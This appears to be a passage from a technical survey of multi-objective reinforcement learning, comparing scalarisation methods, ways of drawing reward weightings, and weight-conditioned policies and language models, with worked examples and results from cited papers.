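In *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026) apply the smooth loss to the expected returns of stochastic policies in a finite process. They prove that if all weights are positive, exactly one return vector is best, and it is Pareto-optimal. Every Pareto-optimal return vector is also best for some set of positive weights.

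Only one return vector can be best. Suppose two different vectors tied for the lowest smooth loss. Because the loss is convex, an equal mixture of their policies would have a lower loss than either, unless every weighted shortfall of one vector exceeded the corresponding shortfall of the other by the same amount. In that case, one vector would be worse on every component, so the two could not have tied.

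Kubo and colleagues also prove that the best return vector changes at most in proportion to the change in the weighting, as long as no weight falls below some fixed minimum. A small change in the weighting therefore moves the solution only a short way along the frontier. With weighted sums, the solution instead stays at one corner over a range of weightings and then jumps to the next.

Their training method uses a weighted sum of the components at each step but recomputes the weights every time. Each component's weight is the amount by which a small gain on it would reduce the smooth loss at the policy's current expected returns. Each update also keeps the new policy close to the old one. As a component falls further behind its ideal value, its weight goes up. The policy can therefore settle in the middle of an edge, whereas a fixed weighting would normally push it to a corner. In the finite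 case, with exact calculations, the gap to the best possible loss shrinks in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of steps.

In a small test with four states, two actions and 100 weightings, weighted sums reached only the corners of the frontier, while the new method reached solutions along its edges. Adding a bonus for randomness to the weighted sum also produced solutions away from the corners, but they fell short of the frontier, as does the penalised policy in the four-answer example.

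Kubo and colleagues then trained weight-conditioned neural networks. They compared six methods on eight benchmark tasks with discrete actions, using eight random seeds and two million steps per task. Their method had the best average rank on hypervolume, at 1.75. A simpler version of it came second at 3.00, and weighted sums came last at 4.25. The differences were much smaller on expected utility, the average value that users with different preferences would get from the solutions. Their method ranked 3.12 and weighted sums 3.88, with overlapping uncertainty ranges. This small difference is not surprising, because researchers usually compute expected utility with weighted-sum preferences, for which the corners are enough. Their method did not have the most even spacing between solutions either.

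On eight continuous-control tasks, the researchers tested only the simpler version because the full update is hard to keep stable. The simpler version tied for the best hypervolume rank among methods that do not learn a model of the environment. These results are encouraging, but average ranks do not show how large the improvements were, and the proofs do not cover neural networks.

### Random directions and hypervolume

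The methods above need some way of choosing the weightings. Golovin and Zhang (2020), in *Random Hypervolume Scalarizations for Provable Multi-Objective Black Box Optimization*, design a scalarisation together with a distribution to draw from, so that the average has an exact meaning. Instead of an ideal point, they use a reference point b, a poor outcome that useful solutions should beat on every component. They draw a direction λ, a list of non-negative numbers whose squares sum to 1, with all such directions equally likely. The score of an answer is

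score = minᵢ [max(0, (rᵢ − bᵢ) / λᵢ)]^d

where d is again the number of components. For a set of answers, take the best score in each direction and average over all directions. The result is the hypervolume of the set, up to a known constant:

hypervolume = c_d × average over λ of the best score in the set

With two components, the constant is π/4.

The two-dimensional case shows why this identity holds. An answer dominates the points on a ray from the reference point in the direction λ until the ray exceeds the answer on some component. This happens at a distance equal to the smallest of the ratios (rᵢ − bᵢ)/λᵢ. For a set of answers, the dominated part of the ray ends at the largest such distance. Sweeping the ray from one axis to the other covers the whole dominated region, so the region's area is a sum of thin wedges, like the area of a circle. The area of a wedge is proportional to the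 square of its length. In d dimensions, its volume is proportional to the d-th power, which is why the score has that exponent.

In the four-answer example with the reference point (0, 0), C wins in about 26% of directions and D wins in the rest. A and B never win because each scores zero on one component and so dominates no area. The total hypervolume is 0.52, with 0.49 from D and another 0.03 added by C. An unsupported answer can therefore win under this scalarisation, but supported answers may never win if the reference point is badly placed. Moving the reference point to (−0.1, −0.1) lets each of the four answers win in some directions.

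Golovin and Zhang use the identity to turn any single-objective optimiser into a multi-objective one. Suppose an optimiser can get within ε of the highest score for any one direction. If it runs on enough random directions and keeps every solution it finds, the collection's hypervolume will be within a small multiple of ε of the whole frontier's. The number of directions in their proof grows roughly as 1/ε^(d+1), multiplied by other factors that also increase with d. Taking this term alone, ε = 0.1 would require a thousand directions for two components and a million for five. Golovin and Zhang believe a better analysis or algorithm could reduce this number. They prove a tighter result for Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to past evaluations to choose the next one. Its hypervolume shortfall shrinks roughly as 1/√T after T evaluations.

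Neither guarantee applies directly to training a language model. Policy-gradient training may not get within ε of the best score, and a single model that trains on one direction after another may not keep the solutions it reached earlier. In Golovin and Zhang's experiments on pairs of standard test functions, hypervolume scalarisation did only slightly better than weighted sums, and the difference was hard to see when the frontier was nearly convex. They did not test more than two objectives.

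The method is still used as a baseline. *Top-k Pareto Bandits* (2026), which studies how to choose several options at once, includes it alongside weighted sums with uniformly drawn weightings. Another baseline in the paper draws a separate direction for each option, so that each is chosen for a different trade-off.

### Costs of the non-linear formulas

Tchebycheff losses need an ideal point. If every component runs from 0 to 1, as with test results, the ideal point can be a list of ones. For control tasks, the best possible returns are generally unknown, and Kubo and colleagues estimate them from data during training. A poor estimate changes which solution each weighting selects. If the designer of the four-answer example wrongly believed that the first component could reach 1.5, the weights (0.78, 0.22) would select A instead of C, and equal weights would select C instead of D. C would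 still be reachable, but a user who asked for a balanced answer would not get one.

If the loss applies to average returns, noise in the estimates of those returns also biases the updates. For the policy that writes A or B with equal probability, the lower of the two average scores is 0.5, but an estimate from a single response is always 0. An estimate from eight responses averages about 0.36, since any imbalance in the sample lowers the minimum. In the method of Kubo and colleagues, the weights for each update are a non-linear function of the estimated returns, so they can be biased even if those estimates are correct on average. Larger samples reduce the bias. A weighted sum with fixed weights avoids it, as does a Tchebycheff loss that scores each response separately, but scoring responses separately gives up the mixtures.

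Non-linear formulas can also waste information in pass/fail rewards. With an ideal point of all ones, a program's Tchebycheff loss is the largest weight among the tests it fails. Until the program passes that test, passing others does not reduce the loss. Hypervolume scalarisation with a reference point of zero loses more information, because one failed test makes the score zero in every direction, as with the binary reward. Weighted sums can already reach every Pareto-optimal reward vector on pass/fail tests, so there is little reason to use a non-linear formula for them. With graded scores, the case for a non-linear formula is strongest when users receive a single response and may want a compromise like C.

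## Choosing how weightings are drawn

Training with random weightings requires choosing a distribution, how many weightings to draw for each prompt, how often to replace them, and whether the responses being compared share the same draws. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues use the uniform Dirichlet distribution in all their experiments. This distribution covers the possible trade-offs well with two or three components, but with dozens it almost never puts most of the weight on one component.

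The distribution of weightings matters most when the policy sees the weighting or when training rewards a set of answers. If the policy writes a single answer without seeing the weighting, its expected reward depends only on the average weighting. Every distribution that treats the d reward components alike has the same average, 1/d for each component, so switching between such distributions changes only the noise in the reward.

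### Uniform draws over many components

To draw from the uniform Dirichlet distribution, take d independent random numbers from an exponential distribution and divide each by their total. A given component then gets more than a share t of the weight with probability (1 − t)^(d−1), which is 0.5^(d−1) for more than half. Two components cannot both have more than half, so

chance that some component has more than half the weight = d / 2^(d−1)

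| Components | Chance that one has more than half | Average size of the largest weight | Same chance with Dirichlet parameter 1/d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 50% | 0.52 | 88% |
| 10 | 2% | 0.29 | 77% |
| 32 | 0.0000015% | 0.13 | 72% |

(The last column is for a more extreme distribution, explained below.) In their coding experiments, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues trained on 24,269 problems with up to 32 tests each. They drew 100 weightings per problem, or about 2.4 million in total. If every problem had 32 tests, there would be only a 4% chance that any of those draws gave one test most of the weight.

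The individual weights are still far from equal. With 32 components, the largest is on average four times the equal share. But a program's score is the sum of the weights of the tests it passes, so the differences largely average out. A program that passes 16 of the 32 tests scores 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.09. If one program passes 8 tests and another passes the other 24, the first scores higher in about one draw in 600.

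Closely matched programs fare better, because tests that both pass or both fail don't affect which one wins. Suppose the first program passes three tests that the second fails, and the second passes five that the first fails. The first wins 23% of draws, whether the problem has 8 tests or 32. Uniform draws can therefore protect a program that is slightly behind, but they do almost nothing to protect a narrow specialist.

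Problems also differ in how many tests they have. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues draw a weighting for each problem with one weight per test, so within the same training run, a four-test problem often gets lopsided weightings and a 32-test problem almost never does.

### Drawing closer to the corners

The simplest remedy is to lower the Dirichlet parameter, α. The probability density of a weighting is proportional to the product of the terms wᵢ^(α−1). At α = 1 the density is constant, so the distribution is uniform. Values below 1 favour weightings that concentrate on a few components, and values above 1 favour nearly equal weights. With 32 components, one component gets more than half the weight in 22% of draws at α = 0.1 and in 72% at α = 1/32.

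Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove that a large enough ideal set has a best answer for every weighting, and their proof holds for any positive α. The value of α still affects how much each answer adds to the reward, and so how strongly training favours it. It also affects which answers a smaller set should keep.

As α approaches zero, nearly all draws land at the corners, where one component has all the weight. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (Onoda, Parmas et al., 2026) uses a reward of this kind. It scores each image on several target modes, such as colours, and adds up the best score in the set for each mode. Apart from a constant factor, this sum is the average of the best score over all the corners. There are only d corners, so the weightings don't need to be drawn at random.

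If each image belongs to exactly one mode and mode i has probability qᵢ, a set of k independent images contains on average

Σ [1 − (1 − qᵢ)^k]

different modes. For k above 1, the sum is largest when all the modes are equally likely. For k = 1 it is always 1, so corner weightings create no pressure towards variety unless the reward depends on a set. In a synthetic test with nine modes and k = 16, training raised the probability of the rarest mode from 1% to 11%, which is almost exactly an equal share.

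Onoda and colleagues also trained an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, on seven colour scores computed from pixels. They drew 12 images per prompt and averaged the best score for each colour. The average was 0.370 for the model trained on the set reward, 0.236 for the untrained model, and 0.227 for a GRPO baseline that scored each image separately. These tests show that corner weightings can work when the modes exclude each other, but they do not compare corner weightings with uniformly drawn ones.

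Corners are a poor choice when a compromise is valuable. In the four-answer example, A wins at one corner and B at the other, so the pair gets the full score of 1. Adding D gains nothing, although D is the best answer under equal weights. In coding, two programs that each pass a different half of the tests would together score 1 at the corners, the same as one correct program. With weightings drawn uniformly over 32 tests, the pair averages 0.57 and the correct program scores 1, which keeps the incentive to combine the two halves.

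Lexicase selection, an evolutionary computation technique that Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues cite as related to their method, is a middle course. It puts the tests in a random order and favors programs that pass the earlier ones. For pass/fail tests, this is like assigning weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on in random order. A program that passes only one of 32 tests would then beat a program that passes the other 31 whenever its test comes first, which happens in one draw out of 32 on average. The two half-correct programs would average about 0.74, still well below a correct one.

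### A test of edge-biased draws

Garmendia, Ceberio and Mendiburu (2026), in *Enabling Population-Based Architectures for Neural Combinatorial Optimization*, compared drawing weights uniformly with drawing them more often near the ends of the range. They trained neural networks to build solutions to graph problems, such as splitting a graph's nodes into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. The reward combines the solution's quality with its distance from a set of earlier solutions, and the network receives the weight on distance as an input.

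Garmendia and colleagues drew the weight on one of two rewards from a Beta(0.2, 0.2) distribution, which is the two-component Dirichlet distribution with α = 0.2. About 67% of its draws fall within 0.1 of 0 or 1, versus 20% of uniform draws. They compared this method with training the same network on uniform draws and with training separate networks, each on one fixed weight. Beta draws produced a better frontier than uniform draws, mostly near the ends, without making the middle worse. The researchers suggest that uniform draws train the network too little on extreme weights.

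The comparison is shown as a plot, so the size of the gain is hard to judge. The network also received its weighting as input, and the problem had only two reward components. The benefit would probably be larger with more components, because uniform draws would reach the extremes less often, but this experiment didn't test that.

### Centring the draws on a target

In a Dirichlet distribution, each component's average weight is its parameter divided by the sum of the parameters, so unequal parameters give unequal average weights. Multiplying all the parameters by a constant above 1 narrows the spread without moving the average. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses this to train reward models from teachers' comparisons of pairs of behaviours. For each comparison, it draws a weighting centred on the teacher's own preferences. If it always used exactly those preferences, the teacher's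 answers would constrain only one combination of the reward components and leave the others undetermined.

The same device could suit a designer who knows the target weighting but still wants variety. On MuSiQue, the target gives 3/7 of the weight to the final answer and 1/7 to each of four citations, but Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues draw weightings uniformly, which gives the answer 1/5 on average. A Dirichlet distribution with parameters (3, 1, 1, 1, 1) would match the target on average. It would give the final answer more than half the weight in 34% of draws, compared with 6% under uniform draws.

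### How many weightings to draw

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues estimate the reward of a set by drawing K weightings, taking the best answer's score under each, and averaging. They retrained their model on MuSiQue with four values of K and changed nothing else.

| Measure | 1 weighting per prompt | 4 weightings | 16 weightings | 100 weightings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| best@1 | 0.529 | 0.666 | 0.682 | 0.660 |
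| best@3 | 0.622 | 0.769 | 0.775 | 0.764 |
| best@30 | 0.688 | 0.864 | 0.862 | 0.860 |

Using one draw (K = 1) was much worse, and using more than four gave no clear gain. Each column is a single training run, so the small differences among the last three columns mean little, but the large drop at K = 1 is unlikely to be due to chance.

A single draw gives the right reward on average, but it is noisy. In the four-answer example, the set containing A and B scores 0.75 averaged over all weightings, and the set containing C and D scores 0.71. A single draw ranks C and D higher whenever the weight on the first component is between 0.3 and 0.7, which happens 40% of the time. The wrong set comes out ahead roughly 27% of the time with four draws, 12% with 16, and about 0.1% with 100. Four draws are therefore unreliable for any one comparison, but they may be enough for training because the errors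 differ from prompt to prompt and partly cancel over thousands of updates.

In practice there is little reason to draw only a few weightings, because the scorer rates each answer once and the algorithm can reuse the stored reward vector for any number of them. In these runs, going from 1 to 100 weightings added 0.012 seconds to a training step of about 117 seconds. However, drawing more weightings does not correct a badly chosen distribution. With 32 components, 100 uniform draws give an accurate average over the distribution, but its weightings hardly ever favour a specialist.

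### Sharing the draws within a group

GRPO compares the responses in a group with one another, so they all need the same weighting. Suppose two responses to a prompt are both A. If the algorithm scores one with weights (0.9, 0.1) and the other with (0.1, 0.9), they receive scores of 0.9 and 0.1, and training reinforces one and suppresses the other even though they are identical. With a shared weighting, any difference in score comes from the responses themselves.

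Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues draw 100 new weightings for each prompt and apply them to all eight sets in its group. Sharing the weightings matters most when few are drawn, because with many, averages over separate draws would be nearly the same.

### How often to redraw

The main method of Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues draws new weightings at every training step. Their baseline with hidden random weightings instead draws one weighting for each training prompt and reuses it whenever the prompt comes up again. On MuSiQue the model saw every prompt once, so the difference had no effect. On ToolRL, a set of tasks in which the model calls software tools, it went through the same 3,920 prompts twenty times. With that much repetition, a model could in principle learn which reward component has the most weight on a particular prompt, even if the weighting is unstated. Redrawing at every pass prevents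 this, and is the safer choice if the aim is to reward each prompt's answers under many trade-offs.

Adikari and colleagues tested a wider range of schedules on a simulated running robot. They trained a population of policies to serve two teachers, one who prefers fast running and one who prefers slow, energy-efficient movement. In the standard version, each policy started with its own weighting of the two teachers, and the algorithm adjusted the weightings during training to spread the policies out. A second version kept the initial weightings fixed, and a third drew a new weighting from the uniform Dirichlet distribution for every gradient update. All three versions reached similar returns for both teachers, with overlapping variation across five random seeds.

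This is weak evidence that the schedule doesn't matter. In the main experiments on this robot, the teachers' preferences over the two underlying reward components were (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). Any weighting of the teachers therefore gives each component between 40% and 60% of the weight, so even the most extreme draw changes the task only slightly. The comparison also didn't measure how much of the frontier the policies covered, only the returns for the two teachers. Adikari and colleagues kept the adaptive version for stability and coverage in other environments.

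### Choosing the next weighting from the frontier found so far

Evenly spaced weightings often give clustered solutions, as on the simulated dam described earlier. Jiang and colleagues correct for this with an algorithm for rewards with two components. It starts with evenly spaced weightings and trains one solution at each for a limited number of steps. It then measures the distances between neighbouring reward vectors to estimate how far along the frontier each solution lies. It picks new weightings that should divide the frontier into equal lengths and continues training each solution from where it stopped. It repeats these steps until the spacing settles.

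For example, suppose weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 on the first component give solutions separated by distances of 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1. Most of the frontier lies between the weights 0.5 and 0.75. If the solution moves at a steady rate between neighbouring weights, the new weights should be 0, 0.52, 0.61, 0.70 and 1. The actual algorithm fits a smooth curve and moves the weights only part of the way to their new values each time (30% in the experiments), because half-trained solutions give unreliable distances.

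The table compares the results with those from evenly spaced weightings under the same training budget. The gap ratio is the longest distance between neighbouring solutions divided by the shortest, so a ratio of 1 means the solutions are evenly spaced. Hypervolumes are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Hypervolume, even weights | Hypervolume, adapted | Gap ratio, even weights | Gap ratio, adapted |
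| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treasure against travel time | 0.00183 | 0.00387 | 17.2 | 1.45 |
| Fishing against collecting wood | 0.240 | 0.239 | 1.75 | 1.12 |
| Mountain car, speed against effort | 890 | 1,110 | 75.0 | 3.75 |
| Summarisation, quality against faithfulness | 3.76 | 4.03 | 5.89 | 2.93 |

Adapting the weightings made the spacing more even on every task. It improved hypervolume substantially on the treasure task but not on the fishing task, where even weightings already worked well. The summarisation test used a 0.5-billion-parameter language model and six weightings. The gap ratio with adapted weightings varied widely between evaluation batches in that test (standard deviation 5.35), so the improvement there is less certain than the averages suggest.

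Optimistic Linear Support, a baseline in the same experiments, also adapts the weightings, but does so to find supported solutions. It trains at weightings where the solutions found so far tie. On the four-answer example, it would first train at the two corners and find A and B, which tie at equal weights, and then train at equal weights and find D. The new ties are at weights of 0.3 and 0.7, where training finds nothing better, so the search ends after five runs with all three supported answers. On the treasure task, it reached a hypervolume of 0.00369, close to the best, with a gap ratio of 26.9.

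These schemes are harder to apply to a language model that has to give varied answers to every prompt, because each prompt has its own frontier, which is hard to estimate from a few sampled responses. Jiang and colleagues avoid the problem by averaging over prompts and training a separate solution for each weighting. With three or more reward components, the frontier is also a surface, so equal distances along a line no longer define an even spread.

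### Components on different scales

A weighting has its intended meaning only if the components have comparable scales. Suppose the designer of the four-answer example records the second score out of 10 instead of out of 1. The reward vectors become (1, 0), (0, 10), (0.8, 3) and (0.7, 7). The same three answers are supported, but the range of weightings that favours each one changes:

| Answer | Share of uniform draws it wins, original scale | Share it wins, second score times ten |
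| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 30% | 4% |
| B | 30% | 81% |
| D | 40% | 15% |

Uniform draws now mostly reward B, even though the answers have not changed. The distortion can be far larger in practice. On the test graphs used by Garmendia and colleagues, a good solution cuts about 24,000 edges, while the distance from earlier solutions lies between 0 and 1. Without rescaling, almost any weighting would in effect maximise the number of edges cut, so Garmendia and colleagues normalise both components before combining them.

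Giving all the reward components the same range may not give them equal influence. GRPO's advantages depend on differences within a group, so a score that varies between 0 and 1 has far more influence than one that stays between 0.90 and 0.92. One solution is to divide each component by its standard deviation within the group. Onoda and colleagues do this to each mode's advantages before adding them up, and GDPO normalises each reward component in a similar way.

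This kind of normalisation made almost no difference in a test on MuSiQue. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues found a best@3 of 0.737 for GDPO and 0.741 for GRPO with eight responses per prompt, and 0.765 and 0.763 with twenty-four. All the reward components in that test already ranged from 0 to 1, so the result is weak evidence about rewards in different units.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can also magnify trivial differences. Suppose seven of eight responses score 0.90 on some component and the eighth scores 0.91. After normalisation, the eighth gets the same advantage as it would for passing a test the other seven fail. If a component has a known range that responses actually use, dividing by that fixed range avoids the problem. It also keeps the meaning of a weighting the same across prompts, which matters if users will later choose the weights themselves.

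## Hiding the weighting from the policy or showing it

A policy that never receives the weighting cannot adapt its answer y to the draw w. The two are therefore independent, and the average reward simplifies:

average of w · r(y) = (average of w) · (average of r(y))

= expected score under the average weighting

Uniform draws average out to equal weights, so the best policy is the same as in ordinary training with equal weights. The random draws only add noise to the updates.

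In the four-answer example, suppose a GRPO group contains each answer once. The update reinforces A when the weight on the first component is above 0.57, which happens in 43% of draws, but it suppresses A more strongly in the rest. Averaged over all draws, the advantages of A, B, C and D are −0.37, −0.38, −0.07 and +0.82. Only D's advantage is positive, as it is with equal weights. Once nearly every response is D, an occasional A scores higher than D in 30% of draws and lower in 70%, so the policy converges to D.

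The equivalence is exact for a plain policy gradient but only approximate for GRPO, which divides by a standard deviation that changes with the weighting. Suppose one answer scores 0.21 higher than another on one component and 0.1 lower on each of two others. It is slightly better on average but scores higher under only 46% of uniformly drawn weightings. If it appears once in a group that otherwise contains only copies of the other answer, its advantage has the same size whether it scores higher or lower, so training on single draws makes it less likely. Averaging the scores over many weightings before normalising removes this effect.

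Changing the scalarisation does not produce variety either. Averaging any scalarisation over the weightings gives each answer one fixed score, and a policy can maximise its expected score by always writing the answer that scores highest. Variety can increase the expected reward only if the reward depends on several answers together or the policy receives the weighting.

### Random loss weighting

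Hidden random weights have also been used in supervised learning, for a different purpose. In *Reasonable Effectiveness of Random Weighting*, Lin, Ye and colleagues (2021) studied networks that learn several tasks at once, with shared lower layers and a separate output layer for each task. At every training step, their method draws one random number per task, converts the numbers into weights that sum to 1, and minimises the weighted sum of the task losses. They proposed it as a baseline for methods that adjust the weights by elaborate rules.

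On a dataset of indoor scenes with three prediction tasks, random weights did 1.04% better than equal weights on average across the metrics, and better than ten of the twelve elaborate methods. Five different distributions with the same average weights all beat equal weights on this dataset. The gains were smaller on two multilingual tasks, where scores rose from 90.00 to 90.25 and from 90.53 to 90.90.

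Lin and colleagues derive the same averaging result and attribute the gains to the noise. They argue that noisy updates can escape sharp minima, where a small change in the parameters greatly increases the loss, and end in flatter ones, which tend to work better on new data. The noise could also slow training. In their convergence bound, the number of steps needed is the number for equal weights multiplied by the number of tasks. In practice the speed was about the same, even with 40 tasks, except for a version that trained on only one random task at each step.

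Each run produced a single network, which the researchers judged by its average performance, so these results don't show coverage of a frontier. The gains also may not carry over to reinforcement learning, where updates are already noisy. On MuSiQue, as described earlier, hidden random weightings left best@30 unchanged.

### Training a policy that receives the weighting

A policy that receives the weighting can write whichever of A, B and D scores highest under it. This gives an average score of 0.79 over uniformly drawn weightings, compared with 0.70 for a policy that always writes D.

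de las Heras Molins and colleagues describe how to train such a policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update. It uses a second network, the critic, to predict future rewards. The steps are:

1. Draw a weighting at the start of each episode.
2. Give the weighting to the policy along with the state, let the policy act, and store the reward vectors.
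3. Give the critic the same inputs and train it to predict a vector, with one expected return for each component.
4. Compare the rewards with the critic's predictions to get one advantage per component, and combine these into a single number with the episode's weighting.
5. Use this number in the normal PPO update.

The critic needs the weighting as an input because the policy's future actions depend on it. From the same state, a policy trained to save energy will collect different rewards than one trained to go fast. Predicting a separate value for each reward component also lets the critic learn about every component in every episode, including those with almost no weight. GRPO has no critic, so the weighting only needs to go into the prompt that each group of responses shares.

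de las Heras Molins and colleagues compared this method with a version that hides the weighting from both networks and with ordinary PPO on a fixed reward. They trained 30 agents per method on each of three games, selected the best, and measured hypervolume on rescaled returns.

| Game | Fixed reward | Random weightings, hidden | Random weightings, shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Team battle game | 1.330 | 0.345 | 0.365 |
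| Snake | 1.168 | 0.310 | 1.021 |
| Tetris | 0.127 | 0.118 | 0.428 |

Showing the weighting gave a larger hypervolume than hiding it in all three games, though only slightly in the battle game. But in two of the games, an agent trained on a fixed reward did better than both, because its higher returns outweighed the conditioned agent's wider spread. The averaging argument concerns the best possible policy, not how close training gets to it, so it does not explain why hiding the weighting did worse than using a fixed reward. Noise from the random draws of weights is one possible cause, but those two agents also had different critics.

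A policy that receives the weighting may still ignore it. In the example, D is a reasonable answer under every weighting, and a policy may learn it first. If A's probability has fallen to 1% by then, only about 8% of groups of eight responses will contain an A, so the policy rarely gets a chance to learn that A is better at (0.9, 0.1). A designer could add a bonus for acting differently under different weightings. But D is the right answer for all weights from 0.3 to 0.7, and a strong bonus would push the policy away from D there too.

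### Reusing experience under other weightings

The early work on weight-conditioned networks used Q-learning, which estimates the return from taking each action in each state and picks the action with the highest estimate. Q-learning can train on old experience. Each stored step consists of a state, an action, a reward vector and the next state, so the algorithm can rescore the step under any weighting without collecting it again.

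PPO and GRPO cannot reuse data as freely, because their updates assume the current policy produced it. A response sampled under one weighting might be very unlikely under another.

In *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abels, Roijers and colleagues (2018) trained a Q-network that takes the weighting as input and outputs a vector of expected returns for each action. They tested it on Minecart, a simulated task in which a cart uses fuel to collect two kinds of ore from five mines. The prices of the ores and fuel form the weighting, and there are seven regions of weightings, each with a different best policy.

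The weighting changed during training, so the algorithm trained the network on two weightings for each stored step. Training on the current weighting helped the network adapt to the change, and training on a random past weighting kept it from forgetting earlier policies.

They also changed which experience the agent keeps. A normal memory discards the oldest steps first, so after a long period with expensive fuel it contains few trips to distant mines. Their diverse memory stores whole episodes and keeps those whose return vectors are far apart.

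The table shows the average regret per episode near the end of training. Regret is how far the weighted return fell short of the best possible. In the "rare changes" columns, the weighting changed every 50,000 steps. In the last column, it drifted continuously towards random targets.

| Method | Rare changes, normal memory | Rare changes, diverse memory | Continuous changes, normal memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
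| One network, weighting hidden | 0.275 | 0.207 | 0.258 |
| One network, weighting shown | 0.184 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Same, trained only on the current weighting | 0.316 | 0.088 | 0.065 |
| Same, trained only on past weightings | 0.218 | 0.102 | 0.149 |
| Several separate networks | 0.139 | 0.063 | 0.670 |

When the weighting changed rarely, the network that wasn't given the weighting as input had to relearn its policy after every change. When the weighting changed continuously, this network settled on one policy for all weightings, as expected from the averaging argument.

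With rare changes and diverse memory, predicting a vector instead of a single weighted return reduced regret from 0.253 to 0.102 for networks trained only on past weightings. The network that predicted a single return did worse even than the one that never received the weighting, which had a regret of 0.207.

### The envelope update

Abels and colleagues train their network for each weighting using the network's own predictions for that weighting. *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (Yang, Sun and Narasimhan, 2019) also uses solutions that its network has learned under other weightings.

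Q-learning trains each estimate towards a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. With a vector Q and the weighting w, the ordinary target is

r + γ Q(s′, a*, w), where a* maximises w · Q(s′, a, w)

Here s′ is the next state and γ the discount factor. The envelope update searches over weightings as well as actions:

r + γ Q(s′, a*, w*), where a* and w* maximise w · Q(s′, a, w′) over all actions a and weightings w′

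Suppose the network's best prediction mistakenly leads to D under the weights (0.9, 0.1) and to A under (0.6, 0.4). The ordinary update at (0.9, 0.1) uses only the predictions for that weighting, so it keeps D, which scores 0.70. The envelope update also scores the prediction stored under (0.6, 0.4) with the weights (0.9, 0.1). A gets 0.90 and becomes the target. Likewise, D becomes the target at (0.6, 0.4), where it scores 0.70 against 0.60 for A, so the network needs to discover each solution only once.

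Yang and colleagues prove that repeated exact envelope updates converge to values that are optimal for every weighting, and that each update multiplies the error by at most γ. The practical algorithm searches only a random sample of weightings, because searching all of them is infeasible. It first trains the network to match whole target vectors. This objective is hard to optimise on its own because the frontier contains many separate solutions, so training gradually shifts to matching only the weighted sums.

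They compared the two updates over five training runs on each of four tasks. One was a binary tree with a different mix of six nutrients at each leaf, arranged so that every leaf is the best under some weighting. With 64 leaves, the envelope update scored 0.987 and the ordinary update 0.914 on a measure that combines how many of the best solutions the agent found with how many of its solutions were among the best. The envelope update also raised average utility from 2.38 to 2.65 in a dialogue task and from 163 to 321 in a version of Super Mario Bros., although the Mario results varied widely between runs. The two updates were nearly equal on a simple treasure hunt.

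When a user can score episodes but cannot state the weights, an algorithm can keep the trained network fixed and search for the weighting that gives the highest scores. On the nutrient tree, this search took 15 episodes to find weightings that placed at least 75% of the weight on the only nutrient that counted toward the score.

### Conditioned language models

A language model can receive the weighting as text in the prompt or through its parameters. The second approach grew out of "rewarded soups", in which developers train one specialist model for each reward component and then average the specialists' parameters:

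θ(w) = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + w_d θ_d

where θᵢ stands for the parameters of specialist i. Each specialist trains only on its own component, so nothing in training tests the mixtures. In the four-answer example, one specialist would learn A and the other B, and nothing ensures that averaging their parameters gives a model that writes D.

*Conditional Language Policy* (2024) addresses this by training the mixtures themselves. It draws a weighting during training, combines the parameters accordingly, and updates them on the weighted reward, so it also trains equal weightings directly. The components can share most of their parameters to save memory. On two summarisation datasets, its models Pareto-dominated existing methods, and one set of parameters served all the trade-offs. *Panacea*, a related method, puts the reward weights into a small low-rank adapter, according to *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning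 of Large Language Models* (2026).

Mixing parameters has a running cost, because a server has to build a new combination whenever a user asks for a different weighting. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, avoid this by writing the weights into the prompt. For each training prompt, their algorithm:

1. Draws a weighting from a Dirichlet distribution, rounds it to tenths and adds a line such as "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2" before the prompt.
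2. Samples two responses from the current model.
3. Scores both on every component, using reward models that see only the original prompt.
4. Labels the response with the higher weighted sum as the winner.
5. Applies the loss from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the winner more likely relative to the loser.

The loss is

loss = −log σ(β [log π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺) − log π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)])

where y⁺ is the winner, y⁻ the loser, π the current model, π₀ the starting model, σ the logistic function, and β a constant that limits drift from the starting model. For a pair consisting of A and D, A wins at (0.9, 0.1) and D at (0.5, 0.5). The labels do not contradict each other, because the prompts are different.

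Gupta and colleagues tested the method with two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model. One task balanced helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other balanced overall summary quality and factual consistency. They measured the average rewards at eleven weightings. On both tasks, the method's frontier dominated those of rewarded soups, prompt conditioning with ordinary reinforcement learning, and a method based on supervised fine-tuning. When another language model judged the responses, the method's win rates were also 3 to 15 percentage points higher than those of the alternatives.

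The exception was a soup of two specialists, each trained on one component with the same DPO loss. Its frontier was wider, and each specialist had the highest score on its own component. But between these extremes, the soup's trade-offs were worse than the prompt-conditioned model's. Both approaches used the same total amount of training.

The distribution of weightings mattered, as expected when the policy is conditioned on them. On the helpfulness task, draws concentrated near the corners produced a model that could be helpful or harmless but could not balance the two. On the summarisation task, draws concentrated near equal weights produced a model that gave almost the same trade-off whatever weighting was in the prompt. The best Dirichlet parameter was 1.0 (uniform draws) for helpfulness and 0.7 for summarisation, so uniform draws were a good starting point but not always best. After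 one pass through the summarisation data, the model covered only a small part of the frontier, and further passes widened its coverage considerably.

### One conditioned policy or several policies

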